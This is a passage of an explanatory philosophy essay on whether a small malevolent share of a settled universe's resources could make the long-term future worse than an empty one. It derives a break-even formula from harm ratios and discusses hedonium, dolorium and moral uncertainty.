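# Whether a small malevolent share of cosmic resources could outweigh a benign majority's share

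## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Axiology is the part of ethics that studies what makes one state of the world better than another. Some philosophers apply it to the very distant future, when people or their successors may have settled a large part of the universe, and ask whether such a future would be good on the whole. The answer depends partly on who owns the universe's resources. Many owners with different values might divide them, and a few might want others to suffer.

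Suppose that people who wish others well own 99% of a settled universe and fill their share with happy lives. One owner holds the remaining 1%, wants others to suffer, and uses all of it to make that happen, and nobody can intervene. Whether this future is good depends on what each share produces, not just on its size. If the one owner produces enough suffering per star, or if suffering weighs heavily enough against happiness, this future is worse than a universe with nobody in it.

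### How much there is to divide

Physics limits the total resources available. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated this limit in *The Edges of Our Universe*, using the standard cosmological model. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this sphere the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can currently observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, uses the middle figure of 10²².

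One per cent of 20 billion galaxies is 200 million galaxies, or about 10²⁰ stars. Even an owner with a billionth of the total would have 20 galaxies.

The totals are uncertain. Ships travelling at only a tenth of the speed of light could reach about a thousandth as much matter, and the calculation would need redoing if the expansion of the universe turned out not to accelerate. This uncertainty matters less for the puzzle than one might expect, because the shares don't change if everyone's holdings shrink by the same factor.

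### Why control might stay divided

The 99% may not be able to stop the 1% from using their share for harm. Forethought raises the possibility that star systems are easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first wave of fast probes could permanently determine who owns nearly everything. Rules for dividing the stars might not help either. First come, first served favours whoever is most willing to grab, and equal shares for everyone alive would give some of the stars to people who use them for harm.

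Distance makes policing even harder. A traveller at light speed who wants to return home, or send a message home, can go only half as far as one who does neither. Half the radius is an eighth of the volume, so for roughly seven-eighths of the galaxies in Ord's affectable universe, an expedition from Earth could arrive but never report what it found. After about 150 billion years, each cluster of galaxies held together by gravity loses all contact with the others, and ours would be left with 55 galaxies. This isolation would stop a disaster in one region from spreading to others, as Ord points out, but it would also stop anyone outside the region from helping.

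Dividing cosmic resources would be harmless if the owners came to agree about what is worth doing, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they will. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health and wealth, largely because these serve almost any purpose. With far better technology, each group could pursue what it values for its own sake, and the agreement may then end. The essay therefore considers futures in which groups with different moral views hold different parts of the cosmos and trade with one another.

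The future may not be divided. A single ruler could take everything before the first ships leave, and then the only question would be what that ruler is like. What would happen if a malevolent owner held 1%, or any other share, is a separate question from how likely that is.

### Why an empty future counts as zero

Calling a future "net negative" requires a zero point for value. Forethought measures the value of a future by comparing it with gambles, the standard method in decision theory. That method fixes how large one difference in value is relative to another, but not where zero lies, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit set zero at different temperatures. Anyone using it therefore has to choose a zero point.

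*No Easy Eutopia* measures the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach is 1. A future has a value of 0.3, for example, if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction.

The same method works below zero. Take a bad future F, and a gamble with a chance q of the best future and F otherwise. Raise q until the gamble is exactly as good as extinction. At that point

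q × 1 + (1 − q) × v(F) = 0, so v(F) = −q / (1 − q).

If a 50% chance of the best future is just enough to make up for a 50% chance of F, then F has a value of −1. If it takes a 90% chance of the best future, F has a value of −9.

Setting zero at an empty future is sensible because a negative value then means that the future is worse than an empty one. It also makes the owners' contributions easy to compare, because an owner who leaves a galaxy barren contributes zero and we can compare every other use of a galaxy with that.

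Extinction differs slightly from emptiness. Forethought defines extinction as the end of humanity without a morally valuable successor, so wild animals could remain, or aliens could later settle the same galaxies. Emptiness, the zero in the puzzle, is a universe in which none of the resources support any experience. A negative total does not mean that anyone should bring emptiness about. Forethought notes that one can think an outcome better and still think it wrong to choose it, for instance because it is wrong to take enormous risks on behalf of other people.

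### Hedonium and dolorium

Hedonium and dolorium are hypothetical forms of matter that mark the upper limits on how much happiness or suffering an owner could get from a given amount of matter and energy. Hedonium is arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and dolorium as much suffering.

According to the *Hedonium* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the researcher Carl Shulman introduced both words in a blog post of 24 March 2012 about whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used "hedonium" in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Some writers use "utilitronium" for the same thing. Others reserve that word for matter optimised for whatever a given version of utilitarianism values, which might be satisfied preferences rather than pleasure.

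Shulman's argument concerned the rates at which hardware could produce pleasure and pain. A hedon is a unit of pleasure and a dolor is a unit of pain. H is the number of hedons that the best possible hardware for pleasure could produce per joule of energy, or per computation, and D is the corresponding number of dolors for the best possible hardware for pain. By default, Shulman expected H to equal D. In a reply, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) compares H and D to miles per hour and points out that such hardware maximises the sum of pleasure or pain, which need not mean the greatest intensity.

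Suppose one device uses 10 joules to produce a single agony worth 100 dolors, and another uses 10 joules to produce thirty milder pains worth 5 dolors each. The first yields 10 dolors per joule and the second yields 15, so the second is closer to dolorium, though most people would probably find the first more horrible to think about. The example assumes that pains come in amounts that can be added up, and Knutsson is not convinced that they do.

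### Suffering that someone intends, and suffering that no one does

Suffering in a settled universe could arise without anyone wanting it. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni sorts the ways suffering could arise on a cosmic scale ("s-risks", short for suffering risks) by the part agents play in them.

Incidental suffering is a by-product of some other aim. For example, a civilisation might run detailed simulations of evolution in which the simulated animals could suffer. Factory farming is the familiar case on Earth. Farmers killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020 to supply customers who wanted cheap meat. Agential, or intended, suffering is suffering that someone causes deliberately. Natural suffering arises without any agent's involvement, as among wild animals, and could persist across a settled universe because no one made stopping it a priority.

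The question is mainly about intended suffering, because an owner who aims at suffering would probably look for efficient ways to produce it, whereas the amount produced as a by-product depends on some other goal. Other kinds of suffering still count, so if the benevolent 99% run painful simulations or spread wildlife from planet to planet, that suffering reduces the value of their own share.

Intended suffering can be a means to something else. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, describes a war in which one side threatens to bring about the worst outcomes it can to make the other side yield. If the threat fails and the threatening side carries it out, the suffering is deliberate, even though that side wanted a surrender and might have preferred that no one suffer.

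### Who counts as malevolent

A malevolent actor, as the term is used here, is an agent who wants others to suffer as an end in itself. That wish can come from sadism, from some forms of spite, or from a belief that the victims deserve it. People who write about the long-term future often use "malevolent" more broadly. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* entry covers people with narcissistic, psychopathic, sadistic or other socially harmful traits. That grouping is reasonable for keeping dangerous people out of power, but it is too broad for this question, because a narcissist might fill a galaxy with statues without wanting anyone to suffer.

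Psychologists tend to define sadism by enjoyment. The narrative review *Sadism*, for instance, describes it as a personality trait marked by enjoying other people's pain or suffering. In *Understanding Sadism*, Jim Buhler (2025) instead defines it as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering", at least in some contexts. His definition suits the question better, since victims are no better off if their tormentor takes no pleasure in their suffering. Buhler also excludes conduct that only looks sadistic. A bullfight crowd, for example, may lack empathy for the bull and like watching something impressive without wanting the bull to suffer.

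Epilepsy trolling is a clearer case. Some people send flashing images to strangers with photosensitive epilepsy, hoping to set off a seizure. Medical Xpress (2013) also reported a laboratory experiment in which participants could direct blasts of white noise at an innocent opponent. Among those who scored high on one of the "dark" personality traits, only the sadists turned the noise up once they realised that the opponent would not fight back, and only they would spend extra time and effort to be able to blast the opponent. A burst of noise is a very small harm, so this is weak evidence of what anyone would do with a galaxy. Still, willingness to sacrifice something in order to hurt others is the relevant trait, because the owner in the puzzle gives up everything else that 1% of the universe could be used for.

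*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler 2025) takes its definition of spite from Nicolas Macé and colleagues, who call an agent spiteful if it is, at least under some conditions, "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Read strictly, this does not require suffering. Someone who hated a rival might tear down the monument that the rival had hoped would stand forever, and be just as satisfied if the rival had died years before. Buhler calls this pure spite and thinks it is rare among humans. What Buhler calls spiteful sadism, in which someone frustrates a preference because doing so hurts the other person, is much more common. An example is eating extra meat in front of a vegetarian to enjoy how much it upsets them. Only spiteful sadism makes an owner malevolent in the sense above. A purely spiteful owner could do a great deal of damage to other people's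 plans without producing any dolorium.

Retributivism is the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if their suffering prevents nothing. Buhler counts the resulting wish to see them suffer as a conditional form of sadism, with revenge porn as one example. This wish can be hard to distinguish from an interest in deterrence, but deterrence cannot explain why people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Retributivism deserves its own name because retributivists may take no pleasure in the punishment and may think of themselves as just. Unlike sadists whose preference is unconditional, they also need someone they regard as guilty, and they have a reason to stop at some point if they believe that a punishment should fit the offence.

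### The argument from numbers

A simple case for optimism is that most people would rather others were happy than suffering, and few want suffering for its own sake. If that stays true, benevolent people will own most of the future's resources and use them to produce happiness. That happiness will exceed the suffering the malevolent few produce, because far more resources will go into producing it.

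In the puzzle, well-wishers hold 99% of the resources and use them for happy lives. Both assumptions favor the optimist, and both are easy to question. A majority of people need not hold a majority of the resources, and people who wish others well may spend their galaxies on something other than happiness.

The remaining assumption is about how much happiness or suffering each share produces. Suppose each per cent of the universe yields one unit of happiness in benevolent hands, so that the 99% contribute +99, and that one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness. If the last per cent yields one unit of suffering, the total is +98 and the optimist is right by a wide margin. If it yields 50, the total is +49, which is still good, though about half of the value is lost. If it yields 99, the total is zero. If it yields 200, the total is −101, and an empty universe would have been better,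 even though the other 99% is as happy as before.

So the argument requires that a benign owner does about as much good with a unit of resources as a malevolent owner does harm, or at least that the harm is not vastly greater. The number of well-wishers doesn't affect whether that is true. The assumption could also be wrong in the optimist's favour. The total rises above +98 if the malevolent owner wastes most of the 1%, or if happiness takes fewer resources to produce than suffering.

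## How large a malevolent share makes the future net negative

In the example where benevolent owners hold 99% of resources and a malevolent owner holds 1%, the total value is zero when the malevolent owner produces 99 times as much suffering per unit of resources as the others produce happiness. The same calculation works for any split, but it assumes a linear view, on which doubling the resources used in a given way doubles their value. If value has a ceiling, the result is different.

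Call the malevolent share m. Benign owners produce an average value of G per unit of resources, malevolent owners produce an average disvalue of B, and for now every owner is one or the other. The total value of the future is then

V = (1 − m) × G − m × B.

The break-even share, m*, is the m at which V is zero. It depends only on the ratio of B to G, which is the harm ratio, R. Dividing by G, the future breaks even when 1 − m = m × R, so

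m* = 1 / (1 + R).

| Harm ratio (R) | Break-even share (m*) | Galaxies, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 billion |
| 9 | 10% | 2 billion |
| 99 | 1% | 200 million |
| 999,999 | one in a million | 20,000 |

The argument from numbers holds at R = 1, where people who want others to suffer would need half of all cosmic resources to cancel the happiness in the rest. In the last row of the table, the suffering in 20,000 galaxies is enough to cancel the happiness in all the others.

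The future's value falls steadily as the malevolent share m grows, passing from positive to negative at m*. As a fraction of what it would be with no malevolent owners, that value is V/G = 1 − m/m*. A malevolent share of half m* therefore destroys half the value. At three times m*, the future is twice as bad as the all-benign future would have been good.

G averages everything benign owners do, so it already includes any suffering they cause as a by-product. If that suffering outweighed their happiness, G would be negative and the future would be net negative even with no malevolent owners, so the formula works only when G is above zero.

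Some resources may produce neither happiness nor suffering. One owner might fill a galaxy with statues, and a treaty might keep other galaxies untouched. If a fraction i of all resources is idle in this way, benign owners hold 1 − i − m, and the break-even share falls to

m* = (1 − i) / (1 + R).

With R = 9, m* is 10% if nothing is idle and 1% if nine-tenths of the universe is idle. It falls because there is less happiness to outweigh, not because the malevolent owners are more efficient. If benign owners leave some of their galaxies unused, one can count those galaxies as idle or let them lower the average G, but not both.

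### What the harm ratio is made of

R combines questions about physics, about people's motives and about ethics, and it is easier to think about as a product:

R = p × u × w.

The production ratio, p, is the most suffering a unit of resources can yield divided by the most happiness it can yield. It compares perfect dolorium with perfect hedonium, whether or not anyone ever makes either.

The use ratio, u, compares how close each group of owners comes to those limits. If malevolent owners produce a fraction s of the possible suffering and benign owners produce a fraction h of the possible happiness, then u = s/h. The ratio depends on what the owners want and how good they are at getting it.

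The moral weight, w, is how much a unit of suffering counts against an equal unit of happiness, and people could disagree about it even if they agreed on every fact about the future.

Because the factors multiply, R can be large even when none of them is extreme. If p and u are both 5 and w is 4, then R is 100 and m* is just under 1%.

Writers on the subject have sometimes conflated p and w. Shulman suggested distinguishing traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones, who give suffering more weight, by the trades they would accept between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson objects that two utilitarians who disagree about such a trade may have different ethics, or the same ethics and different beliefs about how much energy pain and pleasure take to produce. The choice of units can hide the same confusion because, as Shulman noted, some people build a moral weighting into what they call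 a "unit" of pain. They then have to set w to 1, or they will count the same judgement twice in R.

Forethought distinguishes two reasons why a small share of resources, spent on carrying out threats, could cancel most of the future's value. Bads may weigh more than goods (a high w), or some bads may take far fewer resources to create than any goods that would make up for them (a high p).

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (Althaus, 2018) defines a person's N-ratio as how much more important that person thinks it is to reduce bads than to increase goods, and the E-ratio as how much good the person expects the future to contain for each unit of bad. By that person's values, the future is good when the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio. The N-ratio is w, and in a divided universe the E-ratio is (1 − m) / (m × p × u), so the two are equal when m = 1 / (1 +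 R), which is m*. If m is 1% and p and u are both 1, the future holds 99 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, so it is good according to anyone whose w is below 99.

Althaus suggests estimating N-ratios with thought experiments. In one, respondents give the smallest number of people in a utopia that would justify creating a world in which 100 others suffer extremely. Someone who answers 10,000 requires a hundred happy lives for each miserable one. Their w isn't necessarily 100, because the answer also depends on how much happiness or suffering each life contains, and a life of extreme suffering may contain far more suffering than a utopian life contains happiness.

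A single value of w may also not fit every kind of suffering. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression in return for one good hour. If these answers reflect her values rather than confusion, her w depends on the kind of suffering, and R should use the average w for the suffering that malevolent owners actually produce.

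### Where intensity enters

Intense suffering can raise R in two ways. If a more intense experience simply contains more suffering, then intensity affects p, and an agony worth 100 dolors counts the same as a hundred pains worth 1 dolor each. It is unclear whether dolorium would produce a few agonies or many mild pains. Knutsson compares this to choosing between stacking the units on top of one another and laying them side by side, and considers it an open question which gives the larger sum.

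On some moral views, though, a dolor of agony is worse than a dolor of mild discomfort, and w should include that extra badness. Of the two devices described earlier, one yields 10 dolors per joule in a single agony and the other yields 15 in many milder pains. Suppose that no device can yield more than 15 dolors per joule, that the best happiness device also yields 15 units per joule, so p = 1, and that benign owners use the best happiness device. If a malevolent owner chooses the mild pains, R is 1 and the break-even share is 50%.

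If the owner chooses agonies and each dolor of agony counts ten times, w rises to 10, but u falls to 2/3 because the owner reaches only two-thirds of the possible suffering. R is then about 6.7 and m* is about 13%, so the less efficient device does more harm. If intensity had no extra weight, the same choice would have lowered R to 2/3 and raised m* to 60%.

### Two cases with opposite results

Even if suffering takes the same resources to produce as happiness and has the same moral weight (p = w = 1), m* can take almost any value, depending on what the owners do with their resources.

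In one possible future, malevolent owners produce 50% of the suffering their resources could produce. Benign owners also spend galaxies on monuments, spacious homes and nature reserves, and produce only 0.1% of the happiness their resources could produce. Then u = 50 / 0.1 = 500, so R is 500 and m* is about 0.2%. With a malevolent share of 1%, this future is net negative, and about four times as bad as it would have been good if benign owners had held everything.

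In another scenario, most malevolent owners want only to torment a few particular enemies and leave the rest of their territory alone, so they produce only 0.1% of the possible suffering. Benign owners care a good deal about happiness and produce 10% of the possible happiness. R is then 0.01 and m* is about 99%, so the total would still be positive if malevolent owners controlled nine-tenths of the universe.

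m* depends as much on what benign owners do as on what malevolent owners do. If the benign owners in the bleak case raised their output from 0.1% to 1%, R would fall from 500 to 50 and m* would rise to about 2%, just as if the malevolent owners had become ten times less efficient. A malevolent share of 1% would then no longer be enough to make the future net negative. Which of these futures is closest to what would happen depends on the owners' motives, which can't be determined from this arithmetic.

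### When the harm ratio is uncertain

Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that R is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. It seems natural to look for the malevolent share at which the expected value of the future is zero.

One way to calculate the break-even malevolent share, m, is to value a unit of resources in benign hands at 1, whether a unit in malevolent hands does 1 or 1,000 units of harm. If the probabilities of those harms are 90% and 10%, the expected harm per unit in malevolent hands is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9. The expected total value is then zero when m = 1/101.9, or about 1%.

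But one could equally fix the harm done by a unit of resources in malevolent hands at 1 in both cases. A unit in benign hands is then worth 1 or 0.001, with an expected value of 0.9001. The expected total is zero when (1 − m) × 0.9001 = m, so the break-even malevolent share is about 47%.

Both calculations use the same probabilities and the same two possible values of R. But a malevolent share of 10% makes the future far worse than nothing in one calculation and clearly good in the other.

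This resembles the two-envelopes problem in decision theory, where a mistaken calculation makes switching envelopes look profitable. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a player picks one at random. Call the amount in it x. The calculation says the other envelope is equally likely to hold 2x or half of x, which averages 1.25x, so the player should switch. By the same reasoning, the player should then switch back. The mistake is averaging the two cases as if x were the same sum in both. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, x is $10 when the other envelope has double and $20 when it has half. Switching is equally likely to gain or lose $10, so the average gain is zero.

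The researcher Brian Tomasik applies the puzzle to ethics in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. One of his cases is very close to the question about R. Jim has a fairly painless childhood, develops cancer at 23, and suffers for several months before dying. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering and scores them +10 and −1. A negative-leaning utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighed the happiness ten to one. Someone who finds the two views equally likely might keep the happiness at +10 and write the negative-leaning score as +10 and −100, which gives Jim's life an expected value of −40.5. If the suffering stays at −1 instead, the negative-leaning score is +0.1 and −1, and the same life has an expected value of about +4.

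### Uncertainty about facts

Tomasik argues that the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose that pleasure is a certain kind of neural activity, that scientists have measured it in humans, and that they think two elephants together are equally likely to have half or twice as much of it as one human. The human is worth 1 either way, and the two elephants together have an expected value of 1.25. We can't instead fix the elephants' value at 1 and average over the human's, because the human's pleasure has been measured and the elephants' hasn't.

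The same goes for R when the doubt concerns p or u. What matters is the expected value of G and the expected value of B, each worked out on one scale:

m* = E[G] / (E[G] + E[B]).

Averaging the possible values of R gives the right answer only if G is the same in every case. Suppose that p and w are again 1 and that benign owners are certain to reach 0.1% of the possible happiness. Malevolent owners have a 90% chance of reaching 0.1% of the possible suffering, which makes R = 1, and a 10% chance of reaching all of it, which makes R = 1,000. The correct break-even share is then about 1%.

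Suppose instead that malevolent owners will certainly make perfect dolorium. Benign owners will probably make perfect hedonium, but have a 10% chance of producing only 0.1% of the possible happiness. The odds on R are the same as before, but the correct break-even share is about 47%. The small chance that R is 1,000 matters much less here because in that case there is little happiness to lose. Mixed cases fall in between. If R reached 1,000 because suffering rose by a factor of about 32 and happiness fell by the same factor, m* would be about 18%.

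So anyone who is unsure about R for factual reasons needs to say what would make R high. This is a routine task, though it takes more work than assigning probabilities to R.

It assumes that there are objective facts about how much happiness and suffering there is. Althaus thinks there are probably no objective units of either, and Knutsson has similar doubts. If they are right, part of the uncertainty about p is uncertainty about how to compare unlike experiences, which no measurement will settle. The two-envelopes problem would then affect p as well as w.

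### Uncertainty about moral weight

If the uncertainty is about w, there may be no single scale for calculating G and B. Multiplying every number in a moral theory by 1,000 doesn't change what it recommends, so the theory itself doesn't determine how large its numbers should be. But an average across theories depends on how large each theory's numbers are, which is why Tomasik thinks the moral version of the problem can't be solved.

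The effect on m* is easy to calculate. Take p and u as 1, with a 90% chance that w is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. Give benign resources a value of 1 per unit on the view with the low weight and k on the view with the high weight. The break-even share is then

m* = (0.9 + 0.1k) / (1.8 + 100.1k).

Setting k to 1 gives an m* of about 1%, and setting it to 0.001 gives about 47%. As k rises from zero, m* falls continuously from 50% towards about 0.1%, which are the break-even shares of the two views taken separately. The nine-to-one odds don't narrow this range unless a value of k is chosen. On both views, the future is good if the malevolent share is below about 0.1% and bad if it is above 50%.

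One could try to choose k by looking for something that both views value equally and for the same reasons. A person who sets w at 1,000 might agree with the traditional utilitarian about how good happiness is and why, but see further reasons against suffering. Then happiness can serve as the common scale, and m* is about 1%. Another person might reach the same w by thinking that suffering is exactly as bad as the traditional utilitarian thinks, but that happiness is worth very little. Then suffering is the common scale, and m* is about 47%. This approach works best for closely related views, and it requires knowing a person's reasons as well as their w.

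The zero-one rule chooses a scale mechanically, giving each theory's best outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. If benign owners hold everything in the best outcome and malevolent owners hold everything in the worst, the rule amounts to averaging the two break-even shares, and m* is about 45%. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Tomasik quotes, points out that the rule fails for theories with no best or worst outcome, but finite resources remove that difficulty here. Tomasik's other complaint still applies. Under this rule, someone unsure whether only their own welfare matters or that of all animals does would probably have to act selfishly, because improving one life by a tenth of its range is far easier than doing the same for every animal on Earth. The rule assumes that equally much is at stake under every theory, which someone with a w of 1,000 might deny.

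A person could also stop looking for a common scale and act on whichever theory seems most likely. With odds of nine to one, that means using w = 1 and a break-even share of 50%. The philosopher Gustafsson argues that this policy, known as My Favourite Theory, can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite series according to every theory the person takes seriously. Several other methods that avoid comparing theories have the same problem, including My Favourite Option, which picks whatever is most likely to be right. Suppose there are three equally likely theories and three offers to accept or decline. Accepting each offer is worth +1 according to two of the theories and −3 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. My Favourite Option recommends accepting all three offers, for a total of −1 according to every theory.

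Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which factions representing each moral view bargain and divide up the resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop an approach of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They start from the idea that someone with 10% confidence in a theory should spend 10% of their money according to it, and show that simply splitting the money can go badly wrong. For example, a donor might be torn between a theory on which more births are good and one on which births are bad. Splitting the money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme leaves the world as it was. Anti-malaria bed nets are better than nothing under both theories, so representatives who could bargain would fund them.

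Something similar could happen with a divided universe. Suppose the malevolent share will be 1%. To someone with w = 1, that future is nearly as good as one with no malevolent owners. To someone with w = 1,000, it is about nine times as bad as a future with no malevolent owners would be good. If the first person spends money to make space settlement more likely and the second spends money to prevent it, their efforts may cancel out. Both would be glad to see the malevolent share fall, so they could agree to work on that instead. They would still disagree about whether a future with a 1% malevolent share is better than an empty one, because agreeing on what to do would not give them a common value for m*.

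## Whether suffering is cheaper to produce than happiness

Nobody has made hedonium or dolorium, so any estimate of the production ratio, p, has to rest on arguments about what such matter would be like.

### The argument from symmetry

*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman 2012) starts from the prospect of computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using far less energy than the animals do. If such emulations have experiences, an engineer could go beyond copying animals and look for the hardware that produces the most pleasure or the most pain per joule. The production ratio, p, is Shulman's rate for pain, D, divided by his rate for pleasure, H. His default expectation is that the two rates are equal "by symmetry", which would make p exactly 1.

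In the animals we know, pain often seems stronger than pleasure. Shulman grants that a deadly injury may hurt more than an orgasm pleases, but attributes this to evolution, since an animal loses more offspring by dying than it gains from one mating. A designed mind need not have the same imbalance. Shulman also concedes that measuring pleasure and pain involves definitions and value judgements, but thinks the symmetry holds when judged by data such as the choices agents make and the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved. Knutsson wishes Shulman would explain how such data could support H = D.

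Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, objects that Shulman's essay never justifies the words "by symmetry". The phrase could mean only that we know of no reason to expect one rate to be higher, or it could mean that pleasure and pain work alike, so that an engineer could turn a design for one into a design for the other. The second reading would give a much better reason to set p at 1.

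Suppose an engineer could convert any pain device into a pleasure device that uses the same energy and yields as much pleasure as the original yielded pain. Converting the best pain device would give D units of pleasure per joule, so H would be at least D. If the conversion also worked in reverse, D would be at least H, so the two would be equal. If conversion in either direction instead produces devices that need up to c times as much energy as the originals, p lies between 1/c and c. When c is 2 and the other factors are 1, the break-even share is between a third and two-thirds.

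Tomasik, writing on Reducing Suffering, examines which components of pain have an opposite in pleasure. A mind in pain judges its situation to be bad, learns to avoid whatever led to it, thinks "This is awful!" and plans how to make it stop. Each of these has an obvious opposite in a mind that is enjoying itself, but stress hormones and a racing heart don't. In a dialogue Tomasik wrote, a defender of symmetry replies that such bodily changes are probably a small part of what makes suffering bad, and a critic suspects that avoiding and seeking are different kinds of impulse. Tomasik concludes that many of the components could be mirrored, though certainly not all. This concession is useful because Tomasik, who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme torture, has no stake in finding the two alike. But a list of matching components doesn't show how much energy each one takes,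 so it gives no value for c.

### Where zero lies

Turning pain into an equal pleasure also requires a neutral point from which to measure both. Tomasik considers a very simple learning agent whose rewards are numbers between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.3 is a mild pain and 0.7 is an equal pleasure. If the neutral point is 1, nearly everything the agent experiences is suffering.

The effect on p can be large. Suppose every reward takes the same energy to deliver and the neutral point is z. The worst pain is then z units below neutral and the best pleasure is 1 − z units above it, so

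p = z / (1 − z).

Moving the neutral point, z, from 0.5 to 0.9 raises p from 1 to 9 without changing the machine. We can't infer z from the agent's choices either. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards, it is indifferent between two rewards of 0.5 and a pair of 0.3 and 0.7, wherever we put z.

Tomasik thinks the boundary is clearer in complex, human-like minds, because we can compare an unfamiliar experience with a familiar one, such as eating chocolate. This comparison helps only if the most efficient devices resemble us. But a builder who wants the most pleasure per joule has reason to remove everything pleasure doesn't require, and may end up with something closer to the simple agent.

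### Whether there are units to compare

Knutsson's main objection is that "hedons per joule" may not mean anything. He imagines someone asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but we couldn't say which takes more joules to produce without knowing what counts as one of each.

One of the main proposals defines a unit of pleasure or pain as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change a subject can detect. Experimenters could perhaps count these steps for moderate pains in people. Knutsson points out that the idea is imprecise even for such pains and more so for fish, and that for future hardware the count would depend on what the hardware has to do to register a step. A machine might also produce a huge number of tiny steps without suffering very much. By this measure it could qualify as dolorium, while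 a person in agony would score lower because they had fewer steps.

Shulman's appeal to choices suggests a reply. People rarely trade fear against pride, but they often trade pain against pleasure, as when they put up with a gruelling climb for the view. We could call a pleasure and a pain equal if a well-informed agent would only just accept the pain to get the pleasure.

This works fairly well for climbs, but for extreme experiences the exchange rate depends on when one asks. As Tomasik notes, someone being tortured might give up all future pleasure to make it stop, and someone in sufficiently intense bliss might agree to an eternity of suffering to prolong it. Asking the same person in a calm moment doesn't solve this, because people are bad at recalling how awful their worst experiences were. People also make bad choices in ordinary life. If someone injects drugs with a needle that may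 carry HIV, that doesn't show that the pleasure exceeds all the suffering they can expect.

Designed minds add a further difficulty, since a programmer can easily make them choose or report anything. A computer can print that an experience is worth being tortured for. Tomasik therefore counts such a report as meaningful only if it reflects the mind's underlying processes. He thinks a mind could meaningfully judge some pleasure to be as intense as the pain of torture, which supports Shulman. But then we need an account of the underlying processes before we can trust the choices, which were supposed to supply the unit of measurement.

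Counting neuron-equivalents has a similar problem. Knutsson says that to find out whether a given quantity of pleasure takes as many neurons as the same quantity of pain, we must already know what the same quantity is. One could instead define the quantity of an experience as the amount of neural processing it involves. H = D would then be close to true by definition, because a joule runs the same number of neurons whether they produce pleasure or pain. But this definition would not answer the original question of whether a given amount of processing can hurt more than it can please. Knutsson warns more generally that the conception of pleasure and pain that makes them equally efficient may not be the one that matters morally.

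### The cost of design and the cost of running

Knutsson also asks what "optimised" means. It could refer to the best hardware that physics allows, or to the best that anyone is likely to build. The physical limit is the better choice for defining p, because the use ratio, u, can account for any shortfall. Suppose p is 1, but engineers reach 80% of the limit for pain and only 8% of the limit for pleasure. Then u is 10, and so is the harm ratio. If p were defined by realistic hardware, p would be 10 and u would be 1, and the break-even share would be the same.

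H and D cover only the energy a device uses while running. Knutsson notes that they leave out the cost and difficulty of creating the hardware and its software, and that these might be lower for pain. So even if H equals D, a malevolent owner might be able to produce more suffering than a benign owner could produce happiness with the same resources.

How much this matters depends on the number of copies. If a design costs K to develop, and each device costs b to build and e to run over its lifetime, then n devices that each yield q units have a cost per unit of

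(K/n + b + e) / q.

As n grows, K/n approaches zero. Suppose designing hedonium takes all the energy of a million stars, while designing dolorium takes no energy. Benign owners with 99% of the universe have nearly 10²² stars, so the design uses about one part in 10¹⁶ of their stars. Even someone with a billionth of the universe would have 10¹³ stars and would use one ten-millionth of them.

Digital minds are well suited to this kind of copying. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) considers minds that owners could mass-produce. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, quotes their point that even if only a few such minds are affordable at first, the number could soon grow exponentially until something else limits it. Starting from one device, reaching 10²² takes about 73 doublings.

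The energy used for building doesn't vanish in this way, because every copy has to be built. Suppose a pain device and a pleasure device each produce 100 units over their lifetimes and use 90 joules to run, but the pain device takes 10 joules to build and the pleasure device takes 110. The totals are 100 and 200 joules, so pain takes half as much energy. If both devices last a hundred times as long, the totals become 9,010 and 9,110 joules, and the difference shrinks to about 1%. A lasting difference therefore requires hardware that takes a lot of energy to build and wears out quickly.

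A difficult design may also arrive late or never. A delay of a million years loses only about 0.01% of the output of a star that burns for ten billion years. If benign owners never find a good design, they remain far below the physical limit for happiness, and u is high.

Copying also spreads the effort of designing a mind only if the copies count. Some people doubt that a million identical happy minds are much better than one. If they are right, benign owners would need a new design for each mind, and copying would barely reduce any difference in the effort needed to design happy and suffering minds. Malevolent owners would need as many new designs only if a million identical agonies are also not much worse than one.

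### More ways for a mind to go wrong

Suffering may also take fewer resources to produce than happiness because there seem to be more ways to produce it. A burn or a cut hurts in almost any circumstances, while sugar stops being pleasant once an animal is full. A happy life seems to require many things to go right, and one serious illness can spoil it. If minds are like this in general, most random changes to a contented mind would make it less happy, and a randomly assembled mind would be more likely to suffer than to flourish.

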